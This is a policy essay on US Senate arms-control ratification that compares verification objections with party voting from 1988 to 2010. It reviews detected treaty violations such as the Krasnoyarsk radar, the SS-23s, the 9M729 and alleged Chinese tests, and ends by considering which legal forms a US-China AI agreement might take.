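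Supporters reply that without safeguards there would be no treaty. But the INF Treaty had enough support to pass without them, and in 1999 they were not enough to save the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The argument is more convincing for New START, which won 71 votes when it needed 65 and would have failed if seven of the 13 Republicans who supported it had voted no. Isakson and Corker cited modernization and missile defence as important gains, and Alexander and Cochran had sought assurances about modernization funding. At least three others would quite likely also have voted no if the administration had offered nothing.

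## Were the verification objections sincere, or a stand-in for opposition to the treaties themselves?

Republicans who bargained over New START pressed harder for weapons factories and missile defence than for inspections, and some of the treaty's supporters concluded that these Republicans had never cared much about verification. In *Day 3 of Senate debate on New START*, Kimball accused Jon Kyl of hypocrisy for calling the treaty's inspection system weak.

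If senators meant their objections to verification, treaties with better verification should win more votes. If the objections stood in for something else, votes should depend on the president's party and the treaty's terms, regardless of the quality of monitoring. The record from 1988 to 2010 fits the second prediction better. The objectors may still have been sincere, because a senator can believe that a treaty is hard to verify and decide how to vote on other grounds.

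### A treaty with no verification rules

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which George W. Bush signed with Vladimir Putin, is the clearest test of whether the verification objections were sincere. Each country had to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. Neither had to destroy any warheads, and either could withdraw with three months' notice without giving a reason.

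Woolf (2003), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, reported that Russia had wanted a stricter agreement, with definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like those in START. James Jeffords, by then an independent senator, said in the Congressional Record (2003) that Bush had also refused Russian proposals for verifying progress towards the limits. If he was right, senators who wanted verification could have asked Bush to accept measures that Moscow was already offering.

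Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that the administration was relying on three assumptions: the Cold War was over, and the United States would have made the cuts whatever Russia did; a flexible treaty served American interests better than a detailed one; and Russia was unlikely to have the means or incentive to cheat.

Lugar also thought the United States would have enough information. START's inspections would continue until 2009, and Americans were working in Russia under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for the destruction of former Soviet weapons. At one plant, American equipment was dismantling four intercontinental missiles a month. This was good evidence that Russia was scrapping missiles, but the treaty limited deployed warheads. The plant's output did not show how many warheads Russia kept on its remaining missiles.

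Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that conservatives had opposed earlier treaties because the Soviets might hide missiles in barns and woods. The administration was now telling senators that a verification regime was "neither required nor appropriate". Biden still supported the treaty because he thought rejecting it would damage relations with Russia.

John Kerry tried to add a reporting requirement that did not need Russian agreement. His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2003) for 6 March, would have required a National Intelligence Estimate every year. For each Russian strategic weapon, intelligence agencies would have had to state whether they had low, medium or high confidence in their ability to monitor its deployed warheads. They would also have had to assess how well they could monitor the treaty after START expired.

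Lugar replied that Kerry was asking for information outside the treaty, which did not cover the destruction of warheads. Biden said the agencies could not monitor what the treaty gave them no means to monitor. Neither reply addressed Kerry's main request, which concerned the deployed warheads that the treaty limited. If the agencies had little ability to count those warheads, they could have reported that to the Senate with a grade of "low."

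The amendment failed, with 50 senators against it and five absent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jon Kyl vs. Jon Kyl on New START* (2009) describes it as an attempt to add verification requirements to the treaty, but it would have added only reports. Some of the 50 had another reason to vote no. Biden and Lugar had won the administration's support for two conditions and six declarations, and Biden had promised to oppose all further amendments, "even the good ones". One of those conditions already required a yearly report on Russian force levels and on any verification measures the two countries took. The vote therefore shows only that most senators did not think monitoring important enough to reopen the deal.

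The Senate then approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0. Kerry had complained that it contained "a lot of trust but no verification", but he voted for it. Like the Republicans, the Democrats who objected to the missing verification were unwilling to defeat the treaty over it.

### The same senators in 2010

Twenty-four senators voted as Republicans on both the Moscow Treaty and New START, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) and the roll call of December 2010. All 24 supported the Moscow Treaty. Nine supported New START, and the other 15, including Kyl, John McCain and James Inhofe, opposed it.

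| | Moscow Treaty, 2003 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Republican | Democrat |
| Inspections under the treaty itself | None | 18 a year |
| Votes of these 24 Republicans | 24 for, 0 against | 9 for, 15 against |

These senators gave more support to the treaty with less verification. Inhofe complained in 2010 that New START had "remarkably less verification" than START, although he had voted for a treaty with no verification rules.

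However, the two votes differed in more than the president's party. In 2003 START's inspections still had more than six years to run, whereas by December 2010 they had been over for a year. The Moscow Treaty required the United States to do only what Bush had already decided to do. New START limited missiles and bombers as well as warheads, and its preamble mentioned missile defence. The 2008 war with Georgia had also given senators a reason to trust Russia less. The comparison shows that these 15 senators did not require every treaty to have strong verification rules, but it does not show which difference between the votes changed their minds.

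### When more inspection did not bring more votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, gave international inspectors regular access to declared chemical plants. It also let any member request a "challenge" inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The INF Treaty had given inspectors no such right. Yet 26 senators voted against the convention in April 1997, compared with five against the INF Treaty.

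All 26 senators who voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention were Republicans, and the president, Bill Clinton, was a Democrat. But a Republican administration had signed the convention in January 1993, and 29 Republicans voted for it, so party loyalty explains only part of the result.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed more intrusive inspections than the INF Treaty, but cheating was also much harder to detect. A missile is large and needs a launcher, while a small plant can make nerve agent with equipment that also makes pesticides, and can clean up before inspectors arrive. James Woolsey, then Director of Central Intelligence, told senators in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. A senator who voted for the INF Treaty and against the convention could sincerely have judged both by the same standard, the chance of catching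 violations.

Some opponents also feared that foreign inspectors would learn American companies' trade secrets. Stronger inspections made this objection stronger too. Someone can consistently call an inspection system both too intrusive and too weak, since it may burden companies heavily and find little, but a president cannot satisfy both complaints by adding inspections.

### What the vote totals can and cannot show

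Eight of the main arms control votes since 1988 show the same pattern. *Stopping New START?* (Penketh 2010), a guide to the Senate hearings, cites the 1992 vote on START as an example of the large majorities such treaties used to receive.

| Treaty and year of vote | President's party | Verification | Vote | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 | Republican | Inspections of listed sites | 93–5 | 5 per cent |
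| Threshold test ban, 1990 | Republican | On-site measurement | 98–0 | 0 |
| START, 1992 | Republican | Inspections and telemetry | 93–6 | 6 per cent |
| START II, 1996 | Democratic | START's, with additions | 87–4 | 4 per cent |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Democratic | Routine and challenge inspections | 74–26 | 26 per cent |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Democratic | Stations, and inspections on request | 48–51 | 52 per cent |
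| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | Republican | None of its own | 95–0 | 0 |
| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 18 inspections a year | 71–26 | 27 per cent |

On average, 3 per cent of senators voted against treaties considered under Republican presidents, compared with 27 per cent for those considered under Democrats. Opposition showed no similar pattern with how much verification a treaty included. The Moscow Treaty had the least verification, and no senator voted against it.

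START II is the main exception to the party pattern. The first President Bush had signed it, and it would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which made up much of Russia's force. Most Republicans liked those terms and voted for the treaty under Clinton. The terms also mattered in 1999, because the test ban would have permanently stopped the United States from testing its own weapons.

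A statistical study could use the 777 individual votes in these eight roll calls. They are good evidence on party and ideology, because senators in the same roll call differ in both. But all the senators in a roll call vote on the same treaty, with the same inspections, so the 777 votes provide only eight observations on the effect of verification. The treaties also differ in their date, their terms and the country they were meant to restrain.

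Negotiators ask for more inspections when they expect cheating to be hard to detect or the Senate to be suspicious. Even if inspections win votes, the treaties with the most inspections may get the most opposition, much as the patients who receive the most medicine are often the sickest. The averages are therefore poor evidence that verification doesn't matter, though they are good evidence that party does.

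Amendments are a better test in principle, because the rest of the treaty stays the same. Inhofe's 2010 proposal to triple inspections won 33 votes, and at least four of those senators later supported New START without it. Their wish for more inspections may well have been sincere, but it did not decide their votes. Nobody knows whether the others would have supported the treaty if the amendment had passed. A fair test would have required Russia to accept the extra inspections and the Senate to vote again.

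### Senators and officials with several reasons

Kyl's record is the hardest to reconcile with a steady concern for verification. In 2003 he called the Moscow Treaty "a masterstroke" and praised it for being "shorn of" monitoring provisions, among other things. According to Kimball, Kyl also mocked START as a "700-page behemoth". By November 2009 he was warning that the United States would lose valuable information when START expired, and in 2010 he complained that New START's verification was weaker than START's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that he also said it would be "very difficult" for the Senate to support New START without a programme to modernize nuclear weapons.

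Paula DeSutter, the former head of the State Department's verification bureau, faced a similar charge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Verification, GOP style* (2010) called her criticism of New START "pretty daft" because she had served an administration that left verification out of the Moscow Treaty. This is weaker evidence than Kyl's speeches. Senators are freer to disagree with an administration's treaties than its officials, who usually defend them in public, so her service under Bush is little evidence of her private view.

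Robert Smith of New Hampshire called the test ban unverifiable in 1999, but in the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record, he said the "linchpin" was whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. He said anyone who believed it could should vote for the treaty. By his own account, verification was not decisive, but he was not using it to hide his real reason, which he stated openly.

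The timing of the 1999 commitments also suggests that new evidence on monitoring did not create the opposition. Kyl counted 34 votes against the treaty by 14 September, three weeks before the closed briefing on small Russian tests. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the senators whose votes Clinton needed had committed to voting against it before the hearings ended on 7 October. Some of the first 34 may already have had sincere doubts about monitoring, which was an old issue. The October briefings could have influenced some of the 17 who joined them by the final vote.

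Christopher Ford, a conservative former arms control official, changed his mind about one objection when he learned more, as one would expect if the objection was sincere. In the spring of 2010 he warned that New START's definition of a mobile launcher did not cover missiles on railway cars. In July he wrote in *Selling “New START”* (Ford 2010) that people who knew the negotiations had persuaded him that the treaty's overall limits did cover them. He now wanted only a clarification, with a duty to work out verification procedures for any new type of missile.

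Ford's other proposals concerned Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, the powers of the treaty's joint commission and modernization. He did not ask for more inspections of existing missiles. He also accused Democrats of changing their standards, because they had criticised Bush for leaving short-range weapons out of the Moscow Treaty and then accepted the same omission from Obama. The charge has some basis, since Biden and Jeffords had complained about those weapons in 2003.

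Other people crossed party lines. Lugar opposed Clinton's test ban but led Republican support for New START. James Schlesinger had organised much of the opposition to the test ban, but Penketh reports that in April 2010 he told senators it was "obligatory" to ratify New START, despite what he called its "questionable areas". Both men seem to have judged each treaty mainly by its likely effects. John Glenn, a Democrat, withheld his support for a Democratic president's treaty, SALT II, over its monitoring, and proposed specific ways to improve that monitoring.

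### Why an honest standard can change

Lugar defended the objectors in 2003, although he was arguing for a treaty at the time. He said that during the Cold War, Soviet cheating could have threatened the survival of the United States, so senators had legitimately wanted to detect even minor violations. He argued that they could now accept less verification because less was at stake and Russia was friendlier.

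A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Let p be the probability that the other side cheats and d the probability that the United States catches it in time. Let B be the benefit of the treaty if the other side complies, and L the loss if it cheats and escapes detection. Suppose that if the United States catches the cheating in time, it ends up no better or worse off than without the treaty. The treaty is then worth having if:

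(1 − p)B > p(1 − d)L

The left side is the expected benefit from compliance and the right side is the expected loss from undetected cheating. The table gives the value of d above which a senator should vote yes, with benefit and loss in arbitrary units.

| Chance of cheating | Benefit | Loss | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 | 100 | None |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 100 | Over 60 per cent |
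| 50 per cent | 10 | 100 | Over 90 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2 | 100 | Over 92 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 20 | None |

Suppose two senators agree that the monitoring system has a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation. The first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Russia will cheat, and should vote yes. The second thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and should vote no. Both can be sincere when the first calls verification adequate and the second calls it inadequate.

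The calculation also explains much of the vote on the Moscow Treaty. Bush planned to make the cuts whether or not Russia did, so Russian cheating would have hurt the United States little more with the treaty than without it. If L is close to zero, almost no verification is necessary. This is a better defence than trust in Putin, because it would have held even if that trust was mistaken.

The president's party can affect the calculation too. Senators know less than the president about what the other side intends and how the United States would respond to cheating. A Republican senator may reasonably think a Republican president has judged Moscow more carefully, or would punish a violation more firmly. He may be wrong, but voting along party lines is not necessarily dishonest.

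If a senator sees no benefit in a treaty even when the other side complies, B is zero or negative and no chance of detection is high enough to win his support. He may still believe that verification is poor. But he misleads the president if he says better inspections would win his vote, because his real objection is to the terms. Bond came close to this position on New START, although he said openly that he would prefer an exchange of information without any cuts.

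### What would still count against sincerity

The defence could excuse almost any vote, because one can always suppose that a senator's estimate of cheating rose just before he voted no. To test his sincerity, one has to look at what he said and did when he had no treaty to defeat, or when he would have had to give up little for better monitoring.

A senator's verification objections may be a stand-in for opposition to a treaty if his standard changes with the president while the rival and the available monitoring stay the same. In 2009 Kyl blamed the Obama administration for Russia's plans to deploy the RS-24, a mobile missile with several warheads. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START for a Republican administration, recalled that Bush's defense secretary had said publicly and privately that the United States did not care about that missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation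 also found no sign that Kyl had objected in 2007 and 2008, when the Bush administration decided not to seek an extension of START. The group opposed Kyl and may have missed something he said in private. But the expiry date had been known since START took effect in December 1994, and a senator who valued the inspections had good reason to raise the issue before Obama took office.

Refusing cheap improvements in monitoring would also be evidence against a senator's sincerity. In early 2000 the Arms Control Association expected opponents of the test ban to try to end American funding for the treaty's monitoring stations. A senator who had called the stations too weak to catch small tests, and then voted to cut their funding, would need another reason for the vote, such as a belief that American sensors made the stations redundant.

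A third sign would be an objector who gets what he asked for and immediately raises a new verification problem of similar size. David Boren and William Cohen did the opposite in 1988, when they held up the INF Treaty over specific inspection rules and supported it once Moscow had confirmed them. Inhofe's behaviour in 2010 is harder to judge. He skipped the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on New START and said he would keep doing so until it called a witness against the treaty. His request for balance was fair, but it does not suggest that he was waiting for answers about inspections.

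Most of the objectors probably believed what they said about verification, and most would probably have voted the same way even with better verification. There is more reason to doubt Kyl's sincerity than that of the others. He may well have wanted the information from START's inspections in 2009, but in 2003 he praised a treaty for omitting such provisions, and he voted against Kerry's request for a yearly estimate of what American intelligence could see.

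## Did the other side cheat, and was it caught in time?

Senators who objected to verification, sincerely or not, were predicting that the other side would cheat and that the United States would find out too late. Moscow did cheat. It built a radar and deployed a missile that treaties banned, and it kept a large biological weapons programme it had promised to give up. American agencies noticed the radar and the missile before either could change the military balance, but Washington then took years to decide what to do.

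### The SALT I complaints

The 1972 agreements were a temporary limit on offensive missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. In February 1978 the Carter administration answered the accusations of Soviet cheating one by one for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reviewed the answers and found many of them too trusting.

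Some of the accusations were probably wrong. In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviets digging about 150 silos of a new design, which could have added 9 per cent to their land-based missile force. The Soviets said they were launch control centres, and by 1977 the United States agreed. In 1975 something dazzled the infrared sensors on American satellites, and analysts suspected lasers. The administration blamed fires along broken gas pipelines, though the Heritage Foundation doubted that fires could be so bright.

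Other complaints were justified, and the Soviets usually stopped the activity. They admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and they removed a net that hid a test silo. Their use of an air defence radar during missile tests may have violated the ABM Treaty, and they stopped it soon after the United States protested. By then, according to the Heritage Foundation, they had run more than a dozen such tests and had the data they wanted.

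The SS-19 missile mattered more than any of these, although it broke no rule. It had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced. The United States had announced that it would treat a missile that large as "heavy", but Moscow had never accepted that definition. The agreement itself did not define the term, so better monitoring would not have helped.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

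The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors, and since it would take years to build, its construction would give the other side advance notice of a nationwide missile defence.

An American satellite found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, in July 1983. The Soviets had been building it for several years under cloud and through long winter nights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The discovery was public by 5 August, when the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) complained that the Reagan administration had said nothing. In January 1984, Reagan told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty (Reagan Library, 1984).

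Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty permitted such radars anywhere. But in a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the antenna's orientation contradicted the treaty. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site to save money. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cites two former Soviet arms control experts who recalled that a legal site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure.

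Twenty senators, including Bob Dole, John Warner and Jesse Helms, wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the radar's inland site reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which suggested that the radar was meant to direct a missile defence. Hafemeister agrees that the violation was clear but judges that the radar could have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The Soviet accounts support him. American officials had expected the radar to begin operating in 1987, and the satellite found it about four years before then, so the system had worked by the standard of adequate verification.

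The response was much less impressive. A secret staff paper that Powell sent Reagan in July 1988 (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*) shows that, five years after the discovery, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States the right to suspend the treaty. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and none had a military response it wanted to carry out. Some officials feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

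But under both of the paper's options, the United States would sign no new treaty on strategic or defensive weapons until Moscow dealt with the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such a treaty. The Soviets stopped construction in October 1988. A year later Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Dismantling began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

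### The missiles nobody looked for

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23 missiles, which had a range of about 500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 239 and declared in October 1989 that they had finished. In February 1990 East Germany's new government announced that it had 24 SS-23s. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had 24 each, and the Soviets had transferred all 72 about two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The transferred missiles made up nearly a quarter of the known total.

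American satellites spotted some of the SS-23 missiles only after East Germany's announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) said the missiles might have stayed hidden indefinitely if the old governments had not collapsed. Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the United States had had "no inkling" of the missiles.

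Moscow replied that it no longer owned the missiles when it signed the treaty, and that the three countries were not parties to it. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith and later found a "probable" violation involving the missiles' re-entry vehicles. The Americans were partly to blame. According to a Senate report that Hafemeister quotes, their negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles.

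The first Bush administration pressed the new owners to destroy the missiles but told the Senate that it would not delay START over them. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten each, without the parts needed to attach nuclear warheads. A force that small could not have changed the balance in Europe, but this was still a failure of detection. Senators had feared a different failure in 1988, that hundreds of secret SS-20s would go undetected, and none has come to light.

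### The 9M729

Russia began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* explained in 2018 how Russia disguised the tests. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile to any range from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Russia therefore tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of a kind the treaty banned.

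Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to detect this by other means. It had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Obama administration began to mention it to members of Congress in late 2011. If those dates are right, the executive branch already had doubts about Russia's compliance with an earlier treaty when the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, but had not yet begun to share them with Congress. This is one of the best examples for senators who distrust assurances about monitoring.

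American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, then said it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. By then Russia had already deployed it, apparently in December 2016. The Pentagon announced research on a comparable American missile a year after that deployment.

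President Trump said in October 2018 that he would withdraw the United States from the treaty, citing both the violation and China's freedom to build such missiles. In January 2019 Russia offered to put the 9M729 on display. The United States refused because looking at a parked missile does not show how far it can fly. It demanded that Russia destroy the missiles instead. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

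James Mattis had told senators in early 2017, before becoming defense secretary, that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Coats described the missiles as a direct threat to most of Europe. They could both be right, since Russia could already hit the same targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft. If Mattis was right, the violation had limited military value, and the United States detected it about eight years before deployment, which is better than Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification required. But Nitze also wanted to deny the other side the benefit of a violation, and the United States failed to do that. Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty, so withdrawing from it did little to punish Russia.

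### How New START ended

For its first decade, New START worked much as its supporters had promised. The State Department found Russia in compliance each year, and both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. President Biden extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its bases from inspection, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

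The United States could detect this violation without satellites because Russia openly refused inspections and meetings of New START's joint commission. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance for these refusals, but did not accuse it of exceeding the treaty's numerical limits. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month but said that Russia would respect those limits. In return, the United States stopped sending most of its own data.

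There were no inspections for nearly six of New START's 15 years, and American confidence in Russia's compliance declined during that time. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. An excess of that size would not have mattered militarily. But Senator Christopher Bond had doubted in 2010 that intelligence agencies could verify this limit, and without inspectors they could not.

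In *Arms Race 2.0*, Billingslea, Trump's former arms control envoy, urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2025 not to prolong New START's limits. He argued that the treaty was now delaying the American response. Reopening the missile tubes that the United States had closed on its submarines would take two to three years and could not begin while the United States still observed the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

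### The alleged secret tests

The next day Thomas DiNanno (2026), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said China had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". One of the alleged tests was on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

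The international monitors were more cautious. Floyd (2026), who heads the test ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, said its stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. By his coordinates they were about 60 kilometres apart, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, puts them well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. That does not sound like one explosion at the site, although signals this weak are hard to locate. Floyd said the network could identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that level, and the data alone were not enough to determine their cause.

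A rough calculation shows why neither side can settle the matter. The formula for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan converts a magnitude of 2.75 into a yield of six or seven tons, though this is far below the range of the tests it was based on. But setting off the explosion in a large cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the same reading could come from a test of several hundred tons. It could also come from something other than a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the images to confirm or disprove the charge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) firmly denied it. The American government may have better evidence that is secret, but the public evidence does not establish that China tested.

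The charge against Russia is older and even harder to check. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard, and Billingslea told senators that for several years Russia had carried out tests that started a chain reaction. Russia denies the charge. Such explosions can be far too small for the international stations to identify, and they would violate the ban only as the United States interprets it.

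The United States waited more than five years to publicly accuse China of conducting nuclear tests. By September 2026 it was holding confidential talks with China about the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

### Detection without a response

| Case | Conduct began | United States noticed | Public charge or finding | Outcome |
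|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Several years before 1983 | July 1983 | January 1984 | Dismantling began in May 1990 |
| SS-23s | About 1985 | Early 1990, when the owners disclosed them | March 1990 | A few left in 1997 |
| 9M729 | Mid-2000s | By 2008 | July 2014 | Treaty ended in August 2019 |
| New START inspections | August 2022 | At once | January 2023 | Treaty expired in February 2026 |
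| Alleged Chinese test | June 2020 | Not public | February 2026 | Talks by September 2026 |

Hawks conclude from this record that rivals cheat and Washington delays. In 1985 Richard Perle, then a Pentagon official, accused the Carter administration of resolving its complaints against the Soviets by accepting what they had done. The Reagan administration, in which Perle served, had by then listed 14 charges of its own, ranging from certain to questionable, and acted on none of them. Senator Gordon Humphrey warned in 1980 that detection is worthless without the will to respond, and his warning has held up better than most predictions from the SALT II debate.

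Supporters answer that monitoring mostly worked and that no violation overturned the nuclear balance. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that Soviet violations would have "not much" strategic effect even if every charge were true. Reagan's arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, said the next year that American security "has not yet suffered". The gains were also large compared with the violations. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviets destroyed missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while 72 SS-23 missiles escaped destruction. The biggest change in the nuclear balance since 2010 has probably been China's buildup, which includes some 400 missile silos by Billingslea's count and was not forbidden by any treaty.

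Some of the charges were also doubtful. Hafemeister, who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. Reagan sided with the three that said yes. If the United States had retaliated quickly, it would have punished the Soviet Union for something it probably had not done.

On the nuclear treaties, the supporters have the stronger argument about detection, and the hawks have the stronger argument about response. Delay did little military harm when the violation was small, but it showed Moscow that it could cheat with few consequences. American pressure worked over the Krasnoyarsk radar because Gorbachev wanted another treaty, but it failed over the 9M729 because no American offer or threat outweighed Russia's desire for the missile.

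Biological weapons are the hawks' strongest case. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating it in 1984, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then it had run for almost two decades and was making weapons that could have killed huge numbers of people.

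A list like this leaves out any cheating that nobody discovered. *Arms Control Discourse*, by Everard, quotes Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance expert: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The collapse of the Soviet bloc partly filled this gap, as governments fell, officials talked and some archives opened. The SS-23s and the full extent of the biological programme came to light, but no secret force of SS-20s or intercontinental missiles did. This is fairly good evidence about the Soviet Union before 1991, but there have been no comparable disclosures about China, or about Russia under Putin.

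## Would an agreement on AI come before the Senate at all?

Nothing the United States and China had announced about AI by early December 2026 needed a Senate vote. They had promised a channel for reporting incidents, undefined guardrails, and human control of military AI. A limit on what either country could build would probably have to go to Congress, but not necessarily as a treaty.

### Four kinds of agreement

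| Form | Votes needed in Congress | Binding in international law? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Yes | New START, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by legislation | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | None | Yes | Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 |
| Political commitment | None | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

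A president can make an executive agreement alone only if the Constitution or an existing law already gives him the power to carry it out. He can make a political commitment more freely, but a country that breaks one faces only diplomatic consequences.

A document's title does not determine what kind of agreement it is. Kennedy's government set up the hotline to Moscow through a "memorandum of understanding", which was a binding executive agreement that the Senate did not vote on. The Senate also did not vote on a second such agreement in 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

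In 1972, Richard Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate as a treaty, but he asked both chambers to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which is a form of legislation. The Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated something permanent. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Henry Jackson won an amendment asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with inferior forces. The Senate passed the resolution by 88 votes to 2, the same margin as the treaty, so Nixon did not need the easier route of a joint resolution.

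Passing legislation can be nearly as hard as getting a treaty approved. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, only seven fewer than a treaty needs in a full Senate, and the bill must also pass the House. The test ban treaty got 48 votes in 1999, too few for either route. Legislation would help a president who had the support of 60 to 66 senators and a House majority.

### How Congress reviewed the Iran deal

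In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment. John Kerry, by then secretary of state, told a House committee that the deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

Congress had already insisted on a review. A law that the Senate passed 98 to 1 that May required Obama to submit the deal to Congress, along with an assessment of how well the United States could verify it. While Congress considered the deal, he could not lift the sanctions it had imposed. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto.

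This meant that the deal's opponents had to find the votes, whereas a treaty's supporters have to find them. Opponents needed 60 senators to bring the resolution to a vote, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In September they got 58 senators, with 42 against, and the deal survived. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes and apparently had about 42.

The Iran deal also shows that an agreement's legal form doesn't determine how it is verified. The deal gave international inspectors extensive access to Iran's nuclear sites even though it was not legally binding, while the Moscow Treaty was binding but had no inspections of its own. An AI agreement could therefore include detailed monitoring without going to the Senate, although China might not want to open its data centres in return for a promise that the next president could drop.

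Congress had leverage over Obama's nuclear deal with Iran because its own laws imposed many of the sanctions. It would have less leverage over a deal that traded Chinese promises on AI for access to American chips. The Commerce Department sets most of the controls on chip exports by regulation, so a president could probably loosen them without a vote. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop him, probably over his veto.

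### The law on arms limits

A 1961 law, now section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code, bars the president from taking action that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. Because legislation is enough, Nixon could use a joint resolution instead of a treaty.

The law covers only obligations, so presidents have avoided it by making pledges that are not binding. When the Interim Agreement was about to expire in 1977, the two governments announced separately that they would keep to its limits. The Carter administration argued that its statement was not binding and so did not need approval. In 1991 the first President Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later. Bush had made no legal commitment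 to Moscow, so he did not need a vote.

Whether the law would cover a binding AI agreement depends on what the agreement limited. The law does not say whether a computer chip can be an armament. These are rough judgments about some possible terms:

| Possible commitment | Would it limit forces or armaments? |
|---|---|
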